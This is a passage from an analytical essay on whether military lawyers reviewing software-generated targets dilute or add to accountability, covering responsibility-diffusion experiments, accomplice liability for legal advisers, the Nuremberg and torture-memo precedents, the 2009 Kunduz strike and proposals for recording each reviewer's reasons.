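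Adding reviewers could fail to protect civilians any better if each one relaxes because of the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer who feels solely responsible would stop half of all bad targets, while three reviewers who share responsibility would each stop only a fifth of the bad targets that reach them. Together the three would let through 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the single reviewer.

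Cummings draws on psychological research that found people feel less responsible for a task they share with a group, and she suggests that a computer may act as another member of the group. She therefore favours involving as few people as possible in the decision, which, taken literally, is an argument against adding a lawyer.

### What experiments have measured

Nobody appears to have tested machine recommendation and legal approval together. Several experiments have measured parts of the idea, with mixed results.

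In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) let participants order mildly painful electric shocks to another person in return for a little money. They decided freely in some rounds and passed on the experimenter's order in others. In both conditions, brain regions associated with empathy responded less to the victim's pain than they had in people who gave the shocks themselves in an earlier study. The brain-scan results come from only 23 people, after the researchers excluded 12 others for causing too few shocks to measure, so the people most reluctant to cause harm are probably missing.

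A second experiment by Caspar and colleagues suggests that machines do not always add distance. One measure of the brain's response to the victim's pain was stronger when a robot carried out the order than when a person did. However, the robot only obeyed, whereas targeting software makes a recommendation before the commander decides.

In an experiment closer to targeting, cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports that the cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI. But an indirect measure of how much they felt in control of their actions rose in the morally difficult cases. People may say they feel less responsible while still feeling that the act is theirs.

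*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes a non-military experiment in which people divided money with a stranger and could choose to involve an AI. Those who involved the AI gave the stranger significantly less. Generous people were more likely than selfish ones to involve it, apparently because a selfish choice troubled them more. By analogy, commanders with the strongest scruples might be the most eager for a machine's recommendation or a lawyer's approval.

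A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give officers the same target packages with a machine's recommendation, a lawyer's clearance, both or neither, and record how many strikes the officers approved, how long they studied the evidence and how responsible they felt. If the buffers' effects add up, officers given both should approve more bad targets than the other groups and feel less responsible for them.

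### A person who can object, and a record

Defenders of legal review can reply that a lawyer, unlike a screen, can ask questions and say no. Cummings describes some supporting evidence from a flight-simulator experiment, in which people who had to justify their decisions made fewer errors caused by trusting automation and performed better overall. A lawyer who makes an analyst explain a nomination could have a similar effect, but one who only signs it would not.

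Later advice can also reverse the effect of earlier advice. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 changed their answers, in almost equal proportions for robot and human advisers. When the same adviser then urged them to protect civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again.

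The result is encouraging for a lawyer who has to argue against a machine's recommendation, but it also suggests that many of the cadets would follow whoever spoke last. Every cadet received the advice in the same order, and no group went without advice, so some may have changed their answers only because the researchers kept asking.

The other part of the reply is that legal review leaves a record that others can examine later. The CIA's cables were one such record, but the agency refused even to confirm that it had any documents on drone killings. The ACLU filed the Newsweek article in 2011 to show how absurd that refusal had become. An appeals court rejected the refusal in 2013, but in 2016 it allowed the agency to keep the documents' contents secret.

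A useful record of a lawyer's review of a machine-generated target would have to include what the lawyer saw, what the lawyer asked and how long the review took. If it contained only a score and a signed "concurred", an investigator could identify who had signed but could not tell whether anyone had checked, for example, that a targeted workshop made rockets.

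## Can a lawyer be punished for approving an unlawful strike?

A legal adviser who knowingly helps a commander commit a war crime can, in principle, go to prison for it. But there appears to be no public record, in any country, of a lawyer standing trial for advice on a particular strike.

*Crimes of Law* (Off, 2026) surveys the trials of legal professionals for international crimes since 1945. Most of the defendants were judges or prosecutors who had condemned people in sham trials, and none was tried for advising on an attack. Off describes military legal advisers as "largely immune" from legal responsibility for their advice.

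The closest modern American case concerned a lawyer's response to killings that had already happened. After Marines killed 24 civilians at Haditha, Iraq, in 2005, the Marine Corps charged Captain Randy Stone, a battalion lawyer, with dereliction of duty for not investigating more aggressively. According to the ABA Journal's *Marine Lawyer Cleared in Haditha Case*, General James Mattis dropped the charges, writing that any error by Stone did not warrant action under military law.

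### An accomplice needs a crime

A lawyer is usually an accomplice only if someone else has committed a crime, and not every unlawful strike is a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), punishes people who intentionally direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects, or who launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Geoffrey Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, notes that these crimes are almost always defined by conduct, so a high death toll does not prove that one occurred.

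Experts disagree about whether a careless strike can be a war crime. According to Just Security's analysis of the Minab school strike, a mistake caused by an outdated database falls well short of intention. The researcher Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that negligence is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks it would be hard to argue that the Minab planners had not at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians. If Just Security is right, the strike was not a war crime, so a lawyer who approved it did not assist one.

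### Aiding and abetting

The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted people of aiding and abetting if their help had a substantial effect on a crime and they knew they were helping. Hansel explains in *The International Criminal Liability of United States Government Lawyers Authorizing Torture* that prosecutors did not have to prove that the help caused the crime, or that the helper knew the act was unlawful. The tribunal also counted encouragement and moral support as help. In 1998 it held that a helper only had to know that one of several crimes would probably be committed, if one of them was. By this standard, a legal adviser would be guilty if the adviser's opinion substantially helped a commander commit a crime and the adviser knew it probably would.

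Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute looks stricter than the Yugoslavia tribunal's knowledge standard, because the accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Suppose an adviser approves a strike on a house full of civilians to protect a promotion, while privately hoping the strike will not happen. The adviser has the knowledge the tribunal required, but on a strict reading of the Rome Statute, the adviser's purpose was to protect the promotion, not to facilitate the attack.

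An ICC trial chamber took a looser view in July 2025, when it convicted Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, who had financed and supplied militias in the Central African Republic. Heinze (2025), in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, explains that the judges applied the word "purpose" to the help itself and did not require a desire for each crime. Ngaïssona's knowledge of the militias' violent anti-Muslim agenda was enough, though one judge dissented. An adviser who wrote an opinion so that a strike could go ahead would probably meet this test, even without wanting a crime to result.

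Heinze thinks the court sets the threshold for help too low and could convict people for "neutral" contributions made in the ordinary course of a job. Legal advice could be one of these. He discusses a narrower test, under which the help must at least increase the risk of the crime. Approval would usually meet this test if the commander was waiting for it, but perhaps not if the commander had already decided to strike and would have ignored a refusal.

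### Group crimes and common plans

Under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, a person who contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose can be guilty without sharing the group's aim, if they know that the group intends to commit the crime. Rethinking SLIC's *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court* argues that the stricter wording on aiding and abetting may therefore matter little in real cases. But prosecutors would need to prove that the group had a criminal purpose, such as a targeting cell's agreement to bomb homes regardless of who lives in them. Mistaking one house for a workshop would not be enough.

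People who take part in a criminal plan can be guilty as full participants, under what the Yugoslavia tribunal called a joint criminal enterprise. According to Hansel, the participant must intend to carry out the plan, but judges can infer that intent from knowing participation, and someone with considerable authority can participate by failing to protest. The ICC usually requires an essential contribution to a common plan. An Israeli lawyer's approval might meet that requirement more easily than an American's, because an Israeli commander may not proceed against the lawyer's opinion.

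In *Fabricated Legality*, Parsi (2024) suggests aiding and abetting as the main way to hold government legal advisers responsible, and treats the other two as alternatives. Aiding and abetting also seems the best fit for targeting, because an adviser normally gives an opinion on a decision that someone else makes.

Neither the United States nor Israel belongs to the ICC, although the court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza. American military law separately covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, or procures" an offence. Just Security's *US Servicemembers’ Exposure to Criminal Liability for Lethal Strikes on Narcoterrorists* explains that military courts require guilty knowledge and a specific intent to facilitate the crime, which is closer to the Rome Statute's wording than to the Yugoslavia tribunal's. It argues that staff who planned the boat strikes could face murder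 charges as accomplices. The article does not single out lawyers, but the word "counsels" could cover a lawyer who cleared a boat for attack.

The article also explains why such a trial is unlikely. The dismissals of 2025 probably made military prosecutors less willing to bring charges that would anger the President, who could pardon anyone they convicted. An accused lawyer could also argue in defense that they had relied on the administration's own legal opinion.

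### The Nuremberg cases

The best-known trial of lawyers is the Justice case of 1947, in which an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German judges, prosecutors and Justice Ministry officials. Most of the defendants had done more than advise. Franz Schlegelberger, who was running the ministry, signed the order that led to the execution of a Jewish man named Luftgas, according to the website Famous Trials. Luftgas had been sentenced to two and a half years for hoarding eggs, but Hitler wanted him dead. Hansel considers the Justice case a weak precedent for legal advisers because the defendants ran the system themselves.

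She finds a closer one in the Ministries case. In 1942, officials asked the German Foreign Office whether it objected to deporting 6,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz. Ernst von Weizsäcker and Ernst Woermann, two senior officials who advised on international law although neither was technically a lawyer, replied that they had no objections. The tribunal convicted them because they knew the deportation was unlawful and had a duty to say so when asked. It did not matter that the deportation would have gone ahead anyway.

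That decision undermines the excuse that a commander would have struck whatever the lawyer said. But the two men knew what would happen to the deportees, while an adviser reviewing a target package often does not know who is in the building.

Of the Nuremberg defendants, Rudolf Lehmann had the job most like a military legal adviser's. He headed the legal department of the German armed forces' high command, and in 1941 he drafted an order that let troops invading the Soviet Union punish civilians without trial. Another officer wanted the courts to keep the doubtful cases, but Lehmann objected that the troops would then hand over exactly those cases. The tribunal called the provision he secured, which kept such cases out of the courts, one of the most vicious parts of the order. It concluded that he had been willing to sacrifice innocent people to protect the military courts from Hitler's criticism.

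The tribunal also held him responsible for his work on other criminal orders, including the decree under which the Germans secretly took resistance suspects to Germany, and sentenced him to seven years in prison. It did not blame him for the order to kill captured Soviet political officers, because he had made only an immaterial change to its wording.

According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949), the tribunal reasoned that a staff officer who puts a criminal idea into the form of a military order commits a crime, but that guilt requires "a personal act voluntarily done with knowledge of its inherent criminality". Off complains that the judges treated Lehmann much like a field commander and did not examine his role as a legal adviser. The case therefore does not settle how far a lawyer may go in advising on a policy that others have chosen.

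Lehmann wrote rules and did not review individual targets. His closest counterpart today would be a lawyer who drafted rules of engagement telling troops to kill people the lawyer knew were civilians. An adviser who approved a lawful category of targets without realising that a low score threshold had added civilians to the list would be much less comparable to him.

The tribunal's reasoning also helps advisers who object. It said that a chief of staff, who has no command authority, can only bring other people's crimes to the commander's attention. The lawyer in Afghanistan who warned against striking the convoy did that. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues for applying command responsibility to AI target selection. Because legal advisers also lack command authority, that theory fits commanders much better than their lawyers.

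### Professional discipline

A lawyer can face discipline without having committed a crime. American military lawyers need a licence to practise, usually from a state, and most states base their rules of professional conduct on the American Bar Association's model. Lawyers must be competent, which includes inquiring into the facts, and must give independent and candid advice. They may not help a client do something they know is criminal. State authorities can reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaks these rules, and the armed services have similar rules.

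Complaints about targeting advice would rarely get that far. The target package is secret, the client is the military that wanted the strike, and the victims' relatives would not know the lawyer's name.

Commanders can also reprimand a uniformed lawyer or refer the lawyer for court-martial. According to Just Security's analysis of Minab, dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge for a strike like that one, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. They would need to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either on purpose or through negligence. The charge applies only to people subject to military law, so civilian lawyers at the Pentagon or the Justice Department would not normally face it.

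The main American test of whether lawyers can be disciplined for their advice on the law of war concerned the interrogation memoranda. In August 2002 John Yoo, a lawyer at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote a memo advising that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. His superior, Jay Bybee, signed it. In 2009 the department's ethics office concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of his duties. In January 2010 David Margolis, a senior career official, rejected those findings. He decided that the two men had shown poor judgement, so the department did not refer them to their state bars.

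Neither Bybee nor Yoo was prosecuted. Bybee remained a federal appeals judge and Yoo a law professor. Hansel calls the review "rather toothless" and argues that the two men probably aided and abetted torture, because they supplied legal cover, while the Ministries defendants had only failed to object. The comparison is weaker on knowledge, since those defendants knew the deportation was unlawful, whereas Yoo defended his reading of the law. Hansel answers that an accomplice need not know the act is unlawful.

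The lawyers in that case wrote long opinions, which the public could eventually read. An adviser who had 14 minutes to review a secret file is even less likely to face discipline.

### Three advisers and one target

Suppose software gives a metal workshop a high score and nominates it as a target, but the workshop closed last year and a family of four now lives there. In each of three hypothetical versions of the same headquarters, a different adviser approves the strike, and it kills the family.

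Major Hale has seen a recent drone image of a building with washing on a line and a child's bicycle by the door. He thinks it is probably a home, but approves the strike because the commander wants it. If the commander has also seen the image and orders the strike anyway, Hale has probably aided a crime by the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard. At the ICC, his lawyers would argue that he didn't know the building was a home, and they might succeed, because the court has generally required something close to certainty. The doubt would not make the strike lawful, because houses are presumed to be civilian.

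If Hale hid the image, the commander may have made an honest mistake and committed no crime. Hale could still be guilty, because American military law punishes someone who causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, and the Rome Statute covers crimes that a person commits through someone else. Even if he is not guilty of a crime, hiding the image broke his professional duty of candour.

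Captain Lind notices that nobody has confirmed the workshop's use for three years. She suspects that it may have closed, but 40 files are waiting and she does not ask. The ICC would be unlikely to convict her, because she did not know. A court applying the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard could infer knowledge from the circumstances, and would have more reason to do so if she kept quiet because she expected a bad answer than if she was just tired. Dereliction of duty fits her conduct best, and she has probably also broken the rule on competence. If her command allowed 36 seconds a target, she could argue that she had no chance to do the job properly. Prosecutors could reply that she should have told the commander.

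Captain Ortiz asks the question that Lind avoided. The analyst tells him that someone confirmed rocket production last week and shows him a report that later proves false. Ortiz's mistake was reasonable, so he has committed no crime, and he has met his professional duties. His position would be worse if the date he relied on was only the date the software produced its recommendation, and a glance at the file would have shown him that.

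The three files might contain the same signed approval. Only a fuller record of each review could show how the advisers' conduct differed, and it could clear Ortiz and incriminate Hale. Bo points out that ways to log decisions in AI systems already exist.

### More careful or more silent?

Supporters of liability argue that lawyers should face the same criminal law as everyone else, a point that *A Legal Advisor’s Responsibility to the International Community* quotes from a law professor named Newman. Off adds that trials would express condemnation and establish the truth about lawyers' part in atrocities. A practical argument is that commanders and analysts feel safer once a lawyer has approved a strike, but a lawyer who runs no risk by approving it has less reason to check.

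The opposing worry is that lawyers who fear prosecution would give worse advice. They might refuse lawful strikes, hedge every opinion or avoid putting advice in writing. Commanders might then stop asking them, which the law of war would usually allow. American military lawyers already have reason to fear that rejecting a strike will hurt their careers, and a threat of prosecution for approving one could drive good lawyers out of targeting work.

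Punishing honest errors would punish even careful advisers. Suppose one file in 100 contains a false fact that no reasonable question would reveal. An adviser who reviews 16 files a day would approve one of these files about every six days, however careful he or she was.

Nobody proposes to imprison Ortiz, so the disagreement is about Lind. If lawyers can be punished only for knowingly approving an unlawful strike, a careful adviser has little to fear, and neither does one who avoids learning anything inconvenient. Lind would be at greater risk of prosecution if she had asked, received a worrying answer and approved the strike anyway. The threat of prosecution could therefore encourage lawyers to ask fewer questions, which is the opposite of what its supporters want.

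Disciplining lawyers who fail to ask an obvious question would remove that incentive. It would also frighten conscientious lawyers less than a war crimes charge, because they could protect themselves by asking and then recording the answer, or recording that they had no time to get one. It is unclear whether this would work, since neither side can cite a prosecution for targeting advice.

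## Does legal approval protect the commander?

A commander under investigation for an unlawful strike will probably point out that a lawyer approved it. The approval is rarely a defence in itself, because the lawyer only advises the commander, who makes the decision. But it can help a great deal as evidence, because most war crimes depend on what the accused knew and intended, and a lawyer's honest approval may support a commander's claim to have believed that the target was lawful.

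### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the ICC can normally convict only people who acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who bombs a home in the honest belief that it is a rocket workshop has made a mistake of fact and did not intend to attack a home. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the commander only if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, though judges will find an unreasonable one harder to believe.

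A commander who makes a mistake of law knows the facts but misunderstands the rules. Suppose a commander attacks a bakery, knowing that it serves a whole street, because a lawyer wrongly advised that any bakery becomes a target once fighters buy bread there. The commander meant to attack the bakery and knew what it was, and Article 32 does not excuse a person for not knowing that such an attack is a crime.

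A mistake of law can still excuse a commander if it removes the required intent or knowledge. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, the ICC's companion text to the treaty, an attacker is guilty of launching an excessive attack only if they personally judged that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who sincerely accepted a lawyer's advice that eight deaths would be proportionate did not make that judgement. A lawyer's approval is therefore most useful to a commander on proportionality, which is also the question experts answer least consistently.

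Article 33 of the Rome Statute (*Superior orders and prescription of law*) offers a separate excuse to people who obeyed orders. It applies only if they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* describes the article as a contested compromise, because some negotiators thought an order to commit an international crime could never create a duty to obey. The article might help a pilot, but it would not help a commander who relied on a lawyer, because a lawyer's approval, even in Israel, is not an order to attack.

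Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, distinguishes orders that guide subordinates from orders that coerce them, and finds that orders excuse them only to a limited degree, through mistake or duress. Legal advice is closer to guidance, so a commander who relies on it would have to argue mistake.

American military law makes a similar distinction. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, an honest mistake of fact is a defence to some offences, while for others the mistake must also be reasonable. A mistake of law is ordinarily no defence. The manual's commentary makes an exception for some people who relied on a decision by an authorised public official or agency, but not for those who relied only on a lawyer's advice that their conduct was legal. An officer who relied on the Justice Department's opinion about the boat strikes might therefore have a better argument than one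 who relied only on a lawyer at headquarters.

Congress gave legal advice more weight in the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which made good-faith reliance on counsel an important factor in deciding whether interrogators should have known that officially authorised practices were unlawful. That provision covers the detention and interrogation of suspected terrorists, not air strikes.

### What approval can prove

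When a defendant in an American civilian court cites legal advice as evidence of good faith, judges usually ask whether they sought the advice before acting, told the lawyer all the important facts and then followed the advice. The same questions are useful for targeting.

Suppose a colonel tells the lawyer everything the staff know about a building they believe is a metal workshop, the lawyer clears the strike, and the building turns out to be a home. The colonel's defence is an honest mistake of fact. The consultation helps to prove it, because the lawyer can testify to what the colonel knew and asked, and a prosecutor would find that testimony hard to dismiss. A colonel who made the same honest mistake without consulting anyone would have the same defence but less evidence for it.

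If a commander had a report that a family had moved into the target building but left it out of the file for legal review, the approval would be worthless as evidence of good faith. It might even help the prosecution, because the omission suggests that the commander knew the report would change the lawyer's answer.

Software makes it harder to prove that a commander left information out of the file a lawyer reviews. A colonel could reduce the search distance until a nearby school dropped out of the results, and the lawyer would see a file that looked complete. Doing so to get an approval would be strong evidence of knowledge, but a colonel who had accepted a distance someone else chose months earlier would probably be careless at most.

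Advice that a commander ignored can become evidence for the prosecution. The lawyer in Afghanistan who opposed the strike on the convoy says he warned the commander that children were present. If so, the commander could hardly claim not to have known about them, though he might still have believed that the vehicles belonged to the enemy. But overriding a lawyer is not in itself a crime, and a commander who attacks a lawful target against mistaken advice has not broken the law of war.

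Legal approval protects the commander least when the strike is plainly unlawful on the facts he knows. If a colonel orders an attack on a hospital that he knows is full of patients and has no military use, a lawyer's signature does not change his intent, and the lawyer may be guilty too.

The second strike, on survivors from the first suspected drug boat, is a harder case. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Admiral Bradley reportedly consulted his command's senior lawyer before the second attack. If the lawyer advised that helpless survivors were lawful targets, that would be a mistake of law and probably would not excuse Bradley. If he and the lawyer both believed the survivors could still fight, the dispute would be about the facts, and the consultation might support his account. The advice does not appear to be public.

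### Colonel Klein and the tankers at Kunduz

On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from the German base at Kunduz. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the base, feared the Taliban would use them as bombs. At 1:49 the next morning, two American jets bombed the tankers on his order.

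Many of the people on the sandbank were villagers collecting fuel. The dead included two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged 12 and 8. Nobody has established the total, but the government paid the families of 91 people. Geneuss writes in *Criminal Responsibility for the 2009 “Kunduz Airstrike”* that up to 142 people died, most of them civilians.

Colonel Klein does not seem to have asked a lawyer before ordering the strike. The federal prosecutor's decision, the Generalbundesanwalt's *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010), lists three people with him in the command post: the sergeant who directed the aircraft, a captain who passed on an informant's reports, and a record-keeper. Buchholz, Höger and colleagues (2011), in *Die Katastrophe von Kundus*, state that he ordered the strike without a legal adviser or a superior's approval. They were opposition members of parliament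 who wanted Germany out of Afghanistan, but their statement fits the prosecutor's list.

About an hour and a half passed between the discovery of the tankers and the strike. Markus Decker, a newspaper journalist, cited coalition sources who said Klein had time to consult NATO's commander in Afghanistan, the regional command or the German operations headquarters in Potsdam, but consulted none of them.

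The prosecutor examined what Klein believed. Klein had the informant telephoned at least seven times to ask whether any civilians were present, and each time the informant said there were only insurgents. The informant's description matched the aircraft's video. It was the middle of the night during Ramadan, in a Taliban stronghold, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. Klein also chose two 500-pound bombs over 2,000-pound ones and forbade the pilots to attack people running away. Hours earlier he had called off the bombing of a damaged German truck because a building was 65 metres away.

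Other evidence is less favourable to Klein. The answers from all seven calls came from one informant. Geneuss writes that the informant was not at the scene and was passing on second-hand information, while the prosecutor found that Klein believed the informant could see the sandbank. According to Buchholz and colleagues, nobody asked the informant how he told insurgents from civilians. Klein also told NATO headquarters that his troops were in contact with the enemy because that was the only way to get new aircraft, but the claim was not literally true. He refused the pilots' suggestion of a low warning pass over the crowd.

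The prosecutor closed the case in April 2010, five weeks after formally opening it. The relevant war crime in Germany's code applies only to an attacker who "definitely anticipates" excessive civilian harm, and Klein had expected none. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the prosecutor also ruled out murder and other ordinary crimes because he considered the strike lawful under international law. Geneuss argues that a charge of negligent manslaughter was possible.

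Klein escaped prosecution without any legal approval, because the prosecutor accepted his mistake of fact. If a lawyer had been in the room and trusted the same informant, the result would probably have been the same. A lawyer who asked how the informant knew might have prevented the strike. If Klein had learned that the information was second-hand and gone ahead anyway, his belief would have been much harder to defend. Consulting a lawyer can therefore leave a commander more exposed, because the commander can no longer claim ignorance of any facts the lawyer uncovers.

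Klein told a parliamentary inquiry that a commander must decide under uncertainty but is responsible for both his actions and his omissions, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2010). He faced only slight legal consequences. The Local, a news site, reported that the Defence Ministry found no signs of dereliction of duty. He later became a brigadier general, according to *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case*, a page from ECCHR, a human rights group in contact with Hanan. But the defence minister and several generals above him had to resign.

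In *Not prosecuting a Colonel and a Master Sergeant of the Bundeswehr* (2015), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the decision to close the case, finding that it raised no constitutional concerns. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated adequately, but it did not rule on whether Klein should have ordered the strike.

In another disputed strike in Kunduz, in 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. *Two Calls from Kunduz* (2019) notes that people around the world condemned both attacks as war crimes, but the responsible authorities concluded that neither was one.

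### The chain of reliance

Klein was at least close to his evidence, since he watched the video and questioned the informant through the captain. A commander using a machine-generated list may be several steps away from the evidence. Suppose a clerk correctly recorded the metal workshop as a rocket factory four years ago, but it closed a year later and a family moved in.

1. The software reads the old entry, combines it with phone data and gives the workshop a high score.
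2. The analyst relies on the software to have searched the right records, checks two of the sources it lists and finds that they agree. Both derive from the old entry.
3. The lawyer relies on the analyst's statement that the workshop is active, and correctly advises that the law permits an attack on an active rocket workshop.
4. The commander relies on the analyst for the facts and the lawyer for the law, and orders the strike.
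5. The pilot relies on the order, sees a roof that matches the file and drops the bomb.

Everyone in this chain may have acted reasonably, and nobody intended to attack a home. There is probably no war crime unless one of them knew or suspected the truth.

Small error rates add up along the chain from database to commander. Suppose that the database, the software, the analyst and the lawyer each independently introduce a serious mistake into 3 per cent of files, and that nobody catches anyone else's. Each is right 97 per cent of the time, which is enough for a colleague to trust. But 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 is about 0.885, so more than one in ten files that reach the commander contain a serious mistake.

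The commander's position changes once the results of strikes come in. If reviews of the first 200 strikes show that 23 hit the wrong place, the commander may still believe that the next target is lawful, but has reason to know that it might not be. A prosecutor could argue that the commander now knows the system will kill civilians in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the commander meant to hit a military target every time, and it is unclear how the ICC would rule.

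Abraham's sources said the Israeli army knew that about one in ten Lavender selections was wrong, so this problem may already have arisen. A commander who never orders reviews avoids learning about such errors, which is a good reason to make reviews compulsory.

### Responsibility without intent

A lawyer's approval does not discharge the commander's Article 57 duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. This duty of precaution is the most direct form of responsibility that remains after a chain of honest mistakes. It also covers how staff set up the software. Marta Bo writes for the Asser Institute that planners can choose which data sets a targeting platform uses and have it flag old data. In her view, failing to configure these settings properly would breach the duty. Someone may have chosen the settings long before the lawyer or the commander saw the file.

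Breaking this duty is not by itself a war crime, so prosecutors would have to charge someone under a national offence that punishes negligence, such as dereliction of duty in the United States or the manslaughter charge that Geneuss considers. They would also have to show that a particular person skipped a particular check.

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they fail to prevent or punish. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes, while a civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. This makes it easier to hold an officer liable than a minister. Just Security mistakenly applies the civilian test to commanders.

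However, command responsibility has little bearing on the workshop case, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the analyst, the lawyer and the pilot all made honest mistakes, none of them committed a crime, and the software is not a subordinate that can commit one. The doctrine would matter if analysts had knowingly passed homes off as workshops and the commander had ignored signs of it.

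Customary law makes a state responsible for violations by its armed forces, whatever the individuals intended, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that violates the rules to pay compensation where the case demands it. State responsibility should be the strongest remedy when everyone in the chain acted reasonably. But the American view weakens it by treating a strike based on a reasonable, good-faith mistake as lawful, which means there is no violation for the state to be responsible for.

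Relatives may also be unable to enforce the state's responsibility in court. Germany paid 5,000 dollars for each death at Kunduz without accepting a legal duty to do so. In 2016 its Federal High Court dismissed the families' claims, holding that German law on state liability does not apply to military operations abroad.

### Does a lawyer dilute responsibility or add to it?

One argument that lawyers dilute responsibility is that each extra person in the chain gives everyone else someone to rely on, and makes it harder to prove that any one of them knew enough to be guilty. A lawyer's signature also makes the commander's reliance on the target list look more reasonable. Dorsey and Bo warn that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort accountability when people and software work together. A lawyer who signs in seconds could strengthen the commander's defence without having checked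 closely enough to prevent a mistake. The signature may also make the commander feel less responsible.

The contrary view is that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. A commander who knowingly bombs a home is no less guilty because a lawyer knowingly helped, and the lawyer is guilty too. Even when nobody is guilty, the lawyer has a separate professional duty to ask questions and is a witness to what the commander was told.

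Each argument is right about a different kind of strike. If the people involved know that a target is unlawful, the lawyer is one more person who can be held responsible, but if they make an honest mistake, a lawyer who asked no questions mainly adds evidence for the commander's defence. Machine-generated lists probably produce many more mistakes than deliberate crimes, so the argument that legal review dilutes responsibility is the more worrying one for them. But lawyers do not cause the gap in accountability, since Klein had no lawyer with him and nobody was convicted.

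### Recording who relied on whom

Several proposals aim to make each person's role clear. Senator Schiff's bill would require naming a responsible commander, which would prevent a headquarters from attributing the decision to the process. But a name alone does not show whether the commander's belief was reasonable.

Recorded reasons would show more. In the workshop case, the analyst could record checking two sources but not their origin, and the lawyer could record accepting the analyst's statement that the workshop was active. The commander would then see that nobody had independently confirmed that statement. If the strike went wrong, investigators could find the missing check without proving that anyone meant harm.

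The record should also name people outside the usual chain, such as whoever chose the software's data sets, the score threshold and the time allowed for each review. Bo suggests audit trails based on blockchain, a method of storing records so that later changes are easy to detect. This would make it harder to alter the file after a bad strike, but the original entries could still be false.

If four people each spent two minutes writing reasons in every file, a list of 1,000 targets would need about 133 hours of staff time. Software could record which documents each person opened and for how long, so that people would need to write only what they had taken on trust. Staff under pressure might still copy the same sentence into every file, and armed forces might keep the records secret. Most of the factual findings on Kunduz were classified, and the public received a redacted decision.

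Commanders might resist such records because they could become evidence against them. But the records would help a careful commander, because a record of full disclosure and real questions is much better evidence of good faith than a signature. If a lawyer writes "no time to check whether the workshop is still in use", the commander must decide whether to wait for an answer, and can no longer cite the approval to explain why nobody asked.
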